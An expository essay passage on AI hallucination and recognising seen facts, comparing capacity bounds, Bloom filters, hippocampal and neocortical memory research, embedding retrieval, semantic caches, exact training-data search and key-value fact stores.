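Producing many facts can take far more memory than the filter does. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about 1 trillion weights to memorize all the facts in Wikidata if it saw each one 100 times in training.

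### Errors that more memory would not prevent

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) explains hallucination without assuming any limit on memory. Its argument is based on calibration, which next-token training encourages. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear about that often in real text.

Kalai and Vempala use the example of posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of the facts in such posts appear only once in the training data, about half of the facts in new posts will be absent from it. A calibrated model must generate unseen statements about as often as they occur in real text. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the countless plausible false ones, so nearly all of the unseen statements it generates will be false. The lower bound described earlier is therefore the share of facts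 that appear once, minus a measure of the model's miscalibration and two terms that are small if there are many training examples and far more possible falsehoods than facts.

A larger memory would not reduce these errors, because the missing facts were never in the training data. Guo and Li assume instead that the system has seen every fact and must treat everything else as a non-fact. Its errors then come only from having too little memory, so a larger one would reduce them.

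Invented references to books and articles may belong to the second kind. Most publications appear many times in training data, in CVs, indexes and other papers, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since the weights must also hold a lot of other information. If that is the cause, looking references up in a database should help, even one with nothing beyond the training data.

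The two theories also have different implications for abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can avoid hallucinations by abstaining when it is uncertain. In their 2026 paper, they propose that tests should state how they score an abstention. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. But a system that stores 2 bits per fact and assigns the same 80% confidence to every fact and a quarter of the non-facts would accept all of them. If abstaining earned 85%, it would accept nothing. Better scoring makes a model use its uncertainty, but it can't help the model separate facts from non-facts that its memory no longer distinguishes.

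Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple abstention method on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. A shortage of memory would produce this trade-off, but so would other causes, and the test didn't check whether the models had seen the facts.

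A separate store would not remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, a test that counts only right answers still rewards a guess.

### Is it separation that helps, or just more memory?

The minimum applies to both a separate store and a network. Guo and Li construct a store from hash functions that comes arbitrarily close to the minimum for large sets, but it is too inefficient for practical use. Moving 2 bits per fact from the weights to such a store would still leave a false-alarm rate of 25% if the store missed nothing. A separate store can do better only if it has more memory or uses its memory better.

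There are good reasons to expect a separate memory to use its capacity better. In a single network, isolated facts have to share the weights with grammar, reasoning and everything else. Guo and Li show that if the total information in the weights is limited, the more a network uses for general structure, the less it can hold about random facts. Learning common patterns lowers the training loss more than learning rare facts does, so the network tends to learn the patterns first. Techniques that stop a network from fitting noise also discourage it from memorizing facts that look like noise.

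Guo and Li cite an experiment with 400,000 invented profiles that illustrates the result. A network with about 253 million weights reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. One with 7.2 million weights wrote fluent sentences but got almost all of these people wrong. Morris and colleagues found that, as they increased the training data, their models memorized individual examples until their capacity was full, and then memorized less as they began to generalize.

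A separate store can reserve its memory for facts, so the network would not have to keep them. *T1* (2025) proves something similar for checking sums. A near-optimal learner must keep a large amount of information about its training examples in its weights unless it has a calculator, in which case it need not keep any. Facts such as birthdays don't follow a rule the way addition does, so a tool for recalling them would have to store the facts themselves.

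A store is also easier to fill. A Bloom filter records an item in one step, whereas Guo and Li trained their small networks on 30,000 passes through the strings. A designer can choose a filter's false-alarm rate in advance by setting the filter's size, but a developer who adds a billion weights to a network cannot be sure how much of the new capacity will go to birth dates.

Disk space is cheap enough to store the items themselves, which may be the largest practical advantage. At 100 bytes each, a billion sentences take up 100 GB, about 40 times as much as the smallest filter with a false-alarm rate of one in a million. A store that compares complete sentences has no false alarms for exact wording. It can also return the matching record with its source, which is closer to recollection, while a filter returns only "seen".

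So part of the apparent benefit of a two-part system may come from the extra memory. A fair comparison would give a single network the same number of additional bits. The network might not use them well, since in the experiment with Qwen3.5-2B the added weights held about a tenth as much as the weights of the small transformers. Guo and Li attribute this to the fine-tuning method, which allows only limited adjustments to the original model, so this result may not apply to a network that was larger from the start.

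### What the bound leaves out

The theorem is about facts that follow no pattern. When facts do follow a pattern, a system can save memory by storing a rule in place of the facts it covers. But the system then can't answer the seen-before question, because it can't distinguish the facts it has seen from those that merely follow from the rule.

The false-alarm rate in the theorem is also an average over random non-facts, but people rarely ask about random statements. A network that gives similar scores to similar sentences could have a low average rate and still accept most non-facts that closely resemble facts. Hashing avoids this by scattering similar sentences.

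Guo and Li's closed-world assumption counts every unseen statement as a non-fact. This is unrealistic as an account of truth, because any training set omits many true statements. The assumption works much better for deciding whether a statement has been seen before, since a filter that returns "not seen" for a true but unrecorded birthday is correct.

Finally, the theorem treats each fact as an item with one fixed form, and a filter with a low false-alarm rate will almost certainly reject a rewording of a fact it has recorded. Recording every possible wording would multiply the number of items. Converting each fact to a standard form would avoid that, but it requires recognizing when two sentences state the same fact, which takes a network that generalizes.

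## Does the brain use two stores to recognize what it has met before?

A Bloom filter can tell similar sentences apart because hashing gives them unrelated positions, but a network needs similar codes for similar things in order to generalize. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the mammalian brain handles this conflict with two learning systems. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposes that the hippocampus, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, quickly stores particular experiences, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, slowly learns what many experiences have in common.

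The theory grew out of an odd pattern of memory loss in people with damage to the hippocampus and nearby regions. The best-known patient, H.M., had large parts of these regions removed from both sides of the brain. Afterwards H.M. could form hardly any new memories of events and had lost those from the weeks and months before the operation, but seemed to have kept older ones. In severe cases, the loss can reach back 15 years or more. Memories evidently depend on the hippocampus at first and less so over time, a gradual change researchers call consolidation.

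### Why the neocortex learns slowly

McClelland and colleagues asked why the neocortex does not store new memories directly. They found an answer in a small neural network that David Rumelhart designed. The network receives the name of a living thing and a relation, such as "robin can", and has to switch on the right completions, here "grow", "move" and "fly". Eight units between the input and the output encode each living thing.

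The network trained on 500 passes through a list of facts about plants and animals, and its weights changed only slightly after each fact. The robin and the canary ended up with similar codes because the network had to give similar answers about them. This overlap lets the network generalize. When it then learns only that a sparrow is a bird, it gives the sparrow a similar code and correctly answers questions about what a sparrow can do, without having been taught this. As in a language model, nothing in the weights marks such an answer as inferred rather than seen.

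The overlap causes trouble when the network has to learn something quickly. McClelland and colleagues taught the trained network that penguins are birds that can swim but cannot fly, and they did so in two ways:

- In focused learning, they presented the penguin facts over and over by themselves. The network learned them quickly, but it came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly.
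- In interleaved learning, they mixed the penguin facts in with all the old ones. The network needed many more presentations, but it learned about penguins with barely any damage to what it knew about other species.

The network uses the same weights to answer questions about penguins and robins. Teaching it that penguins can't fly also shifts its answer for robins toward "can't fly", and nothing corrects this unless the network soon sees the robin facts again.

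Interference can be far worse than this. In an experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, a network learned a list of word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel" and then a second list that paired the same first words with new partners, such as "locomotive–banana". It lost nearly all of the first list before it got any pair on the second list right. People who have mastered the second list can still recall more than half of the first.

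Codes that overlap less would reduce the interference, but the network would lose much of its ability to apply what it knows about one bird to another. McClelland and colleagues therefore suggest that a new experience is first stored in the hippocampus, where codes barely overlap. The hippocampus later replays it to the neocortex many times, mixed with other experiences, so that the neocortex gets interleaved learning even from a single event. (A later theory adds that consolidation should stop when it would harm generalization.) There was some evidence for replay in 1995. Groups of hippocampal neurons that had fired together while a rat explored a new place fired together again when it later rested or slept, but had not done so while it slept beforehand. There was little evidence that these patterns then reached the neocortex.

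Protecting old knowledge is a good reason for a brain to have two systems, but it doesn't follow that having two systems also helps the brain judge whether it has met something before.

### A model of recognition with two parts

In *Modeling Hippocampal and Neocortical Contributions to Recognition Memory*, Norman and O’Reilly (2003) worked out what each system could contribute to that judgement. They built a computer model that represents each item as a pattern of 24 features, each with ten possible values. The model learns a list of items and then identifies which items in a test were on the list.

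The cortical part has 1,920 units, which compete to represent each item. A new item activates many of them weakly. Learning strengthens the connections to the units that responded best, and these then suppress the others. As a result, a studied item activates fewer units more strongly. Norman and O'Reilly take the average activity of the 192 most active units as the item's familiarity. The model can't recover any details of what it studied from this single number. An unseen item that resembles a studied one activates many of the same units, so it also seems familiar.

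The hippocampal part supplies recollection, the retrieval of details from a particular past encounter. It works as follows:

1. The item's features activate a layer in which only a few units respond to any one item. Because so few are active, two items rarely share many of them, even when their features overlap. This is pattern separation.
2. Learning links the active units to one another and, through a further layer, back to the item's features.
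3. At test, an item or a fragment of one reactivates some of these units. If it reactivates enough of them, the links bring back the rest, and with them the features of the studied item. This is pattern completion.
4. The model compares what it has recalled with the item in front of it. The score is the number of recalled features that match, minus the number that don't, divided by 24.

The comparison lets the model reject a near miss. If the model has studied the word "rats" and the test word is "rat", it may recall "rats", detect the mismatch and answer "new". Psychologists call this recall-to-reject. A person who remembers that Forger's birthday is October 2 can reject October 12 in the same way, without searching memory for October 12.

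In the basic simulation, the model studied 20 items that shared 20% of their features on average. It then had to distinguish ten of them from ten unseen items. The familiarity scores of seen and unseen items formed two bell curves that overlapped heavily, so any threshold produced both misses and false alarms. Most unseen items and some studied ones triggered no recall, but every item with a recall score of 0.2 or more had been studied. With a suitable threshold, the hippocampal part therefore misses some studied items but accepts no unseen ones, the reverse of a Bloom filter. When it recalls nothing, the item may be new or the model may have stored it too weakly.

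### Near misses, one at a time and in pairs

Norman and O'Reilly then made the unseen items harder to reject by copying studied items and altering some of their features. As these lures shared more features with the originals, they became steadily more familiar, and the cortical part got worse at rejecting them. In the hippocampal part, lures triggered almost no recall until they shared more than 60% of their features with the original. They started to trigger recall of enough matching features to pass for studied items only when they shared more than 80%. By then, many also triggered recall of features that didn't match, which studied items almost never did, so the model could reject any item that produced a mismatch.

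The cortical part did much better when it saw a studied item and its lure together and had to choose between them. It then needs only the difference between the two familiarity scores, and the variance of that difference is

Var(S − L) = Var(S) + Var(L) − 2 Cov(S, L),

where S is the familiarity of the studied item and L that of the lure. Suppose that people pay more attention to some items than to others while studying. An item that got a lot of attention will be very familiar, but so will its lure. The scores rise and fall together, the covariance is large, and the difference stays fairly constant even though each score varies a lot. When Norman and O’Reilly added this kind of variation, the covariance cancelled 62% of the variance for lures that shared 92% of their features with the original. It cancelled none when they paired the studied item with a lure for some other item.

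The hippocampal part of the model did no better when a studied item was paired with its own lure than with another item's lure. With another item's lure, the model has two separate chances to answer correctly, by recalling the studied item or by rejecting the lure. Those chances overlap when the lure resembles the studied item beside it, because if recall fails for one, it usually fails for the other.

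So a system may do well on a forced-choice test through familiarity alone, and may still accept a near miss shown by itself. This is another reason to be cautious about GPT-5's multiple-choice results.

Familiarity can also mislead about facts, because each part of a false statement may be familiar. Norman and O'Reilly tested this by having the model study A with B and C with D, then testing whether it would reject A with D. The hippocampal part did better, but the cortical part still scored well above chance because some of its units had come to respond to combinations of features. Familiarity is therefore a poor but still useful guide to which name goes with which date.

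### Patients who lose one kind of memory

If the model is right, people who must rely on familiarity should struggle with similar lures in a yes/no test but not in a forced choice. Norman and O'Reilly checked this with Juliet Holdstock and Andrew Mayes, who had tested Y.R., a patient with damage to the hippocampus but not to the cortex around it. Y.R. studied pictures of objects, such as a horse, and later had to tell them from pictures of very similar objects. Y.R. scored more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average of healthy people in the yes/no test, but slightly above that average in the forced choice.

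Healthy people found the yes/no test slightly easier than the forced choice, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why Y.R. failed it. Y.R. also scored normally, on average, on 15 other yes/no tests with less similar lures, eight of which healthy people had found harder than the one Y.R. failed. These results fit the model very well, but they come from one patient, and the team had not yet tested the further prediction that Y.R. would do worse on a forced choice when the lure resembled a studied item other than the target.

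Not all other patients with hippocampal damage fit this pattern. *Bigger is better!*, a study of hippocampal volume and memory in healthy young men, contrasts two lines of research. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues found that damage early in life impairs recall but can spare item recognition, while others found that damage in adulthood impairs both.

The strongest support for two processes would be a patient with the opposite problem, weak familiarity and normal recollection. Such patients are very rare. *Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe* (Yonelinas, 2025) describes one, known as N.B. Surgeons had removed N.B.'s left perirhinal cortex, a region beside the hippocampus, to treat epilepsy. Researchers then measured N.B.'s familiarity and recollection with several methods. One used confidence ratings, on the assumption that people who recollect details will be very sure of their answers.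 Another required quick answers, because familiarity arrives sooner than recollection. With each method, they found that N.B. had lost familiarity but not recollection.

Argyropoulos, Dell’Acqua and colleagues (2021), in *Functional Specialization of the Medial Temporal Lobes in Human Recognition Memory*, found a similar pattern in M.H., who has damage to the right perirhinal cortex. Using both methods with pictures of faces and landscapes, they compared M.H. with seven patients with hippocampal damage. The table gives the distance from the healthy average in standard deviations.

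| | Recollection | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| M.H. | −0.33 | −1.91 |
| Seven patients with hippocampal damage | −0.73 | −0.57 |

M.H. clearly had the greater problem with familiarity, but the hippocampal patients were worse than healthy people at both recollection and familiarity. Argyropoulos and colleagues related the scores of all nine of their patients, including one with damage to both regions, to the volume of each brain region. Patients with a smaller hippocampus tended to have weaker recollection. Weaker familiarity went with a smaller parahippocampal cortex, another neighbouring region, but not with a smaller perirhinal cortex. They suggest that slight parahippocampal damage, too small to count as a lesion, might explain the loss of familiarity in both M.H. and the hippocampal patients. With only nine patients, this explanation is tentative. The evidence for two processes is stronger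 than the evidence for any particular location of familiarity, and Yonelinas also rejects a simple match between one process and one region.

In the newest patient study, *The Strength of Target Representations Drives Mnemonic Discrimination*, Kirwan, Chipman and colleagues (2026) tested a 21-year-old student whose right hippocampus had been surgically removed. The student saw 128 pictures of everyday objects and later had to distinguish exact repeats from similar objects (lures) and new ones. The student recognized the repeats as well as healthy people did, whether tested after a few minutes, a day or a week, but was worse at identifying the lures when tested after a few minutes.

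After a day, this difference no longer appeared on the standard measure, though a more sensitive one based on confidence ratings still showed a deficit for the closest lures. Healthy people's scores had also dropped by then, which leaves less room for a difference. In a separate group of 81 healthy people, the score for similar objects fell from about 0.47 to 0.1 in a week, on a scale where 0 means no discrimination. The student's left hippocampus was intact, so we can't tell from this case how well someone without any hippocampus would reject lures.

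### One signal or two?

Some researchers think that recollection and familiarity are the same signal at different strengths. Kwon, Rugg and colleagues (2023) describe this single-process view and the evidence for it in *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory*. On this view, brain damage weakens memory in general, and whatever requires the strongest memory fails first. That would explain why some patients with hippocampal damage lose both recollection and familiarity. When researchers matched patients and healthy people for memory strength, the two groups' confidence ratings followed similar curves, which suggests that earlier differences came from strength alone.

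A related worry is that tests of recollection are often simply harder. *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* notes that amnesic patients usually have more trouble with recall than with recognition, but that healthy people also find recall harder.

Y.R. is hard to explain with a single signal, having passed tests that healthy people found harder than the one Y.R. failed. So is M.H., who did worse than the hippocampal patients on familiarity but, at least numerically, better on recollection. A single signal would have to be both weaker and stronger in M.H. than in them. *Hippocampal–anterior thalamic pathways for memory* describes a group comparison of patients who had had a type of brain cyst. Researchers compared the nine patients with the smallest mammillary bodies, which receive signals from the hippocampus, with the nine with the largest. All three methods indicated that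 the patients with the smallest had lost recollection but kept familiarity.

Recordings of brain activity are less decisive. Kwon and colleagues describe many experiments in which a signal over the front of the head accompanied familiarity, about 300–500 milliseconds after an item appeared, and a later signal further back accompanied recollection. In others, the signals for both appeared in the same place and were stronger for recollection.

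On balance, the evidence favours two processes, but it comes from a handful of unusual patients. In an AI system, a single score for how well something matches past experience can't reliably separate near misses from real memories, because a new item that closely resembles a well-learned one may score higher than an item the system saw but learned poorly. Remembering details of the original experience can settle such cases, whether or not the brain uses a separate process to retrieve them.

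### When recollection is wrong

Recalled details help only if they are correct, and both the model and people can recall them wrongly. When Norman and O'Reilly raised the average overlap between items from 20% to 40.5%, pattern separation broke down. The same few units responded to many different items and became strongly linked to the features that most items shared. The model then "recalled" these common features for both studied and unseen items, so a high score was no longer evidence that it had studied the item.

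This matters for a store of facts, because "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" shares most of its wording with every other birth date written in the same format. Hashing does not have this limit, and a store that imitated the hippocampus too closely would lose this advantage.

In Norman and O'Reilly's simulations, partial damage to the hippocampal part of the model sometimes lowered accuracy more than removing it completely. The damaged part could no longer separate patterns, and its unreliable recall masked the useful information in familiarity.

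False memories can be as convincing as real ones. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* (Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim, 2026) lists the main tests for studying them. In one, the Deese–Roediger–McDermott test, people might study related words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and later be sure that they also saw "sleep", which was not on the list. According to Kirwan and colleagues, the theory attributes false alarms partly to false familiarity and partly to false recollection, so even the sense of retrieving a particular past event can be mistaken.

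Kirwan and colleagues found a case of this in healthy people. For most items, confident answers were more often right than hesitant ones. For the lures that most resembled a studied object, the opposite was true even a few minutes after study, because people often said with high confidence that they had seen exactly that object. They attribute this to pattern completion, in which the lure brings back the memory of the original so completely that people mistake the lure for the original. They also warn against treating the standard lure score as a direct measure of pattern separation, since it depends partly on how people turn a memory into an answer.

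An artificial store can avoid this error by returning the original record unchanged and comparing it with the question word by word. If a network makes the comparison instead, so that the store can accept rewordings, the network may still overlook the difference.

### Knowing a fact without remembering learning it

The larger difference from the proposed AI system is that people have no episodic record of learning most of what they know. McClelland and colleagues give the example of someone who watched Neil Armstrong step onto the moon on television, during a family party for a grandfather's 70th birthday. Each time the person thinks or hears about the landing, the neocortex learns a little more of what these occasions have in common, which includes Armstrong's words but not the party. Eventually the person may know exactly what Armstrong said but not remember where they first heard it.

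If the hippocampal record fades faster than the neocortex can learn from it, the details specific to one occasion are lost and only those common to many occasions remain. This is a sensible way to build general knowledge, but a poor way to tell whether a person has met a particular fact before, because a search for the episode would find nothing even though the person has met the fact.

Facts can also enter the neocortex with little help from the hippocampus. Even people with profound amnesia can gradually learn material they meet often enough, though they may only be able to use it in the kind of task in which they learned it. They can also learn general patterns. After studying strings of letters that follow an invented grammar, amnesic patients are as accurate as healthy people at judging whether new strings follow it.

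Robin Sloan's sense of having no record of Claude's invented Ruby methods therefore probably did not come from simply searching an episodic store, since he did not always recall a time and place even for real methods. Some of the "tether" that real knowledge seems to have may come from the neocortex, perhaps as familiarity with a particular name in a particular context. If so, human experience is weaker evidence for a separate store than it first appears. The brain also does not meet the requirement for a complete store, because the neocortex keeps using facts after their records have faded. A developer who wants a system to report "not seen" reliably would have to keep the kinds of records that a brain loses.

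### Can one system do both jobs?

Some recent models raise doubts about how separate the two systems need to be. Predictive coding is a theory of the neocortex in which each layer of a network predicts the activity of the layer below and learns from its errors. These networks can recall particular images, which seems to be a function of the hippocampus. Fontaine and Alexandre (2025), in *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex*, tested how well this ability holds up as the number of images grows.

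In one experiment, a small network was trained on handwritten 4s and 7s, then given the top halves of ten training images to complete. After training on just 64 images, it restored the originals but reconstructed unseen digits poorly. After training on about 10,000, it reconstructed new digits as well as old ones but no longer recalled the individual images. It produced realistic digits with the wrong details, and sometimes added a bar across the middle that the original lacked, because many other training images had one.

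Fontaine and Alexandre conclude that a cortex-like network can hold a limited number of episodes and loses them as it learns general patterns. This supports the 1995 theory, and language models similarly stop memorizing individual examples once their capacity is full. But the network had only 35 units in its middle layer, and Fontaine and Alexandre did not test how many more images a larger one could keep.

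By contrast, the episodic store in *GENESIS* (D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues, 2026) can't work without the generalizing, or cortical, network. This network first compresses an image, such as a red 6, into a short code. The store keeps the code with a key, a further compressed version used for searching. The model turns each new image into a key too and finds the most similar key in the store. The store never contains the image itself, so the cortical network has to rebuild an image from the stored code to recall the episode.

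The model recognized images less accurately as the list grew from 5 to 200 items, and its accuracy fell further when the keys could carry less information, because the keys became harder to tell apart. Accuracy here means how often the closest key belonged to the right image. It doesn't measure how often the model would mistake a new image for one on the list, because a new image always has a closest key too.

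GENESIS reproduces the way human memories drift towards the gist of what happened, because its cortical network fills in whatever the code leaves out. When D'Alessandro and colleagues reduced that network's capacity to the minimum, its codes for different red 6s converged on a single typical one. Even if a store preserved such codes perfectly, they could not be used to identify which red 6 the model had been shown. An AI system can avoid this loss of detail by storing the original text, but it still needs keys of some kind to find the right passage among millions.

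## Can a searchable index of past text answer the question?

Many AI systems already give a language model with ordinary weights an index, which is a searchable collection of text passages stored outside the network. The model can draw on these passages when it answers. The difficulty is finding the right passage and noticing when there isn't one.

### Searching by meaning

Most of these systems search with embeddings. An embedding model is a network that turns text into a fixed-length list of numbers and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The system computes a list for every passage in advance. It then computes a list for each question and returns the passages whose lists are closest, usually by cosine similarity. A search for "Forger's date of birth is 2/10/96" can therefore find the stored sentence about October 2, 1996, which a Bloom filter would miss.

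The embedding model's training determines which texts count as similar. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that a model trained to match paraphrases won't necessarily place a question near its answer, because the two use different words.

### Two ways to use an index

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, which consults its index before every token:

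1. The trained model reads through a collection of text once. At each token, the system stores the model's internal state (1,024 numbers) together with the token that came next.
2. When the model is about to predict a token, the system finds the 1,024 stored states closest to the current one.
3. Each of these neighbours counts towards the token that followed it, with a weight proportional to e^(−d), where d is its distance. The system scales the weights so that they add up to 1.
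4. The system mixes the resulting probabilities with the model's own.

The mixing formula is

p(y | x) = λ · p_index(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_model(y | x),

where x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the index counts. A λ of 0.25 worked best when the index held the model's own training text from Wikipedia. It lowered the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is hesitating between, from 18.65 to 16.12. A model that had trained on 100 million tokens and could search 3 billion also beat a model that had trained on all 3 billion, by 13.73 to 15.17. The index helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

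But the formula discards the information needed to tell whether the text has been seen before. Suppose the text so far is "Anya Briar Forger was born on October", and the three closest stored states are at distances 1, 3 and 3. If the first was followed by "2" and the others by different dates, the index gives "2" a probability of 79%. Now suppose the index has never held the name, and the closest states, all from sentences about other people, are at distances 101, 103 and 103. The date that followed the closest state still gets 79%, because the scaling in step 3 leaves only the differences between distances. The weight λ is also the same in both cases.

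Retrieval-augmented generation, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches the index once or a few times per question, rather than at every token. The system finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model writes an answer. The model can then quote a passage and name its source.

Most people have encountered this second design. Bing Chat, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity all use it (*OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). According to *Attention Is Not Retention* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026), the memory features of ChatGPT and Claude also store text about the user outside the weights. Nearest-neighbour language models have mostly stayed in research. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) used their mixing formula but replaced the embedding distances with counts of exact word sequences in trillions of tokens.

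### The closest match is not always a match

An embedding search always returns a passage, because some passage in the index is always the closest. It also returns a similarity score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to count as a match. If the score is below that threshold, the system can report "not found".

Suppose that the index contains the sentence "The museum lent the painting to the library", and consider two others:

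- "The library borrowed the painting from the museum" states the same fact, so it ought to count as seen.
- "The library lent the painting to the museum" reverses the relation, so it is a near miss.

The near miss uses the same words as the stored sentence, while the paraphrase replaces two of them. An embedding model that weights wording heavily may well score the near miss higher. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) measured a real case with a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, but negating the sentence gave 0.98. A threshold of 0.95 would accept both versions, one of 0.97 would accept only the negated one, and one of 0.99 would reject both.

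*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states that whenever a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, every threshold that accepts the right one also accepts the wrong one. A single familiarity score creates the same difficulty in memory research.

Embeddings register when a sentence's meaning is reversed, but differences in wording can outweigh that change. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared 20 decisions with reversed and faithfully restated versions, using nine embedding set-ups. In all 180 cases, the reversal stayed closer to the original than the faithful restatement did. But people usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, and restate it by writing a new one. The reversals shared about 72% of their words with the originals, and the restatements only 6%. When the researchers matched the two kinds for shared words, the reversal moved the embedding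 further in 29 of 36 comparisons. This sensitivity to meaning is little help in a store whose users ask in their own words, because their wording can differ widely from the stored text.

A semantic cache stores past questions with a language model's answers, and reuses an answer if a new question is similar enough to an old one. *TweakLLM* (2025) tested this on similar questions from Quora. At a similarity threshold of 0.70, about 10% of the accepted matches were wrong. With one scoring model, a threshold of 0.97 cut the errors to 3%, but the cache then found only about a fifth of the true matches.

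A similarity threshold that works for one embedding model can be useless for another. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) found that a similarity of 0.55 was typical of a question and its nearest neighbour under one model. Under a second model, two random questions had an average similarity of about 0.74, so almost any two questions would have passed a threshold of 0.55.

A larger store also produces more false matches. If an unrelated passage has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, a search of a billion passages will return about a thousand of them. Zahn and colleagues abandoned a fixed threshold of 0.75 because right matches fell below it as their store filled up. They attribute this to crowding, but although new records can score higher than the right one, they can't change its similarity to the question.

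A second model can check the matches. An embedding model processes each text separately, whereas a cross-encoder reads both together and can compare their details, much as the hippocampal model compares what it recalls with the item in front of it. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) used a cross-encoder to check doubtful matches in a cache that, with a loose threshold, returned a wrong answer to 11–34% of requests. An off-the-shelf checker helped slightly on one dataset and made results worse on another. Training it on labelled examples from each dataset raised its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.88 on one and from 0.60 to 0.71 on another. The trained checker beat a fixed threshold in all 18 comparisons, though it was still far from perfect. When people checked the labels, they found many mistakes among the most similar pairs, so the true error rates are probably lower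 than 11–34%.

### Exact search over the training text

An exact search needs no threshold, because a string of words either occurs in a text or does not. Scale used to be the obstacle, but Infini-gram overcomes it with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows that position. All the places where "Forger was born on October 2" occurs are next to one another in the list, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part left to search. For 1.4 trillion tokens this takes about 40 halvings, and Liu and colleagues report an average search time of less than 20 milliseconds. If the string is absent, the search returns a count of zero.

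The index takes up 7 bytes per token, about three and a half times as much as the tokens themselves. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text using a compressed structure from genetics research that is only 44% as large as the text. Searching it is slower. Counting a string of up to ten characters takes at most 0.4 seconds, but counting a string of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds.

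OLMoTrace applies exact search to a model's answers. It searches all the training data of OLMo 2's largest version, about 4.6 trillion tokens, including data from the later stages in which the model learned to follow instructions. For each position in an answer, it finds the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the training data, and it drops any run that lies inside a longer one. It keeps the runs with the rarest words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical-length answer.

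The index covers everything the model trained on, so it meets the requirement of a complete record, which an ordinary retrieval index does not. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace could show documents in the training data with those exact words. This doesn't establish that the phrase is true, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as evidence for the model's answer or as its cause. Any developer with access to a model's full training data could build the same tool.

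A short match may also be a coincidence. When Xu and colleagues searched web text for questions from standard AI tests, they found "Where do you buy vegetables?" in an unrelated passage of dialogue. Such coincidences made up 1–3% of the test questions they had flagged as present.

The larger weakness is that a count of zero applies only to one exact wording. Infini-gram mini even distinguishes capital from lowercase letters. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) gives an example from programming, where someone can rename variables without changing what the code does. Each new name interrupts the match, which leaves short fragments that many documents share. After such renaming, OLMoTrace usually failed to rank the true source first for passages of more than 15 tokens.

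Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such searches can miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, for duplicates of problems in two programming tests. They counted two problems as duplicates if learning to solve one was enough to solve the other, whatever the wording. They embedded all the later training data and 1% of the main training text, took the closest matches, and had a language model judge them. Then they ran the usual filters, which mostly look for shared strings, on the duplicates. No single filter caught more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters caught 10.9% of the duplicates for one test and 0.6% for the other.

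These duplicates are looser than a reworded birth date, so a search for facts would probably miss fewer. But on CodeForces, the harder test, the embedding search's closest match was a true duplicate for only 28% of the problems, while 76% had at least one among their 100 closest matches. A system that looked only at the top result would often have concluded that the problem was new. The judge also missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem covered only part of the other.

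Some tools fall between exact and embedding search. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds while allowing for similar, extra or missing words. It finds many rewordings, but it again needs a similarity threshold. "Bronze medals" scores 0.62 as a match for "gold medal" because the two words for metals occur in similar contexts. Yoneda and colleagues say that it is often hard to find a threshold that is neither too tight nor too loose, so their program lowers it step by step until it has enough matches. That is useful for exploring a corpus, but wrong for a program that should sometimes report that it has found nothing.

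### Looking a fact up by its key

A system that first converts facts to a standard form can match them exactly and still tolerate some rewording. Zahn and colleagues propose storing each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Anya Briar Forger", "date of birth" and "October 2, 1996". A hash of the subject and relation gives the record's address. If someone asks about a person who is not in the store, the address is empty and the lookup returns "not found" without using a threshold. If someone asks whether Forger was born on October 12, the lookup returns October 2, which shows that the dates differ.

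They compared separate records with a simple neural memory that holds every fact in one shared grid of numbers, M. Each fact has a key k (the embedding of a question) and a value v (the embedding of its answer), and the memory adds up the products of the two. Looking up fact j then gives

M k_j = v_j (k_j · k_j) + Σ v_i (k_i · k_j), with the sum taken over all the other facts i.

The first term is the correct answer, and the sum is interference. If every key has length 1 and any two keys have a similarity of 0.7, the correct answer gets a weight of 1 and every other answer gets 0.7. With five facts in memory, the wrong answers have a combined weight of 2.8, and with 75 facts they have almost 52.

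In a test with questions roughly that similar, the shared memory got 40% of answers right with five facts, 5% with 20 and 1.3% with 75, which is no better than guessing. The separate records gave the right answer every time.

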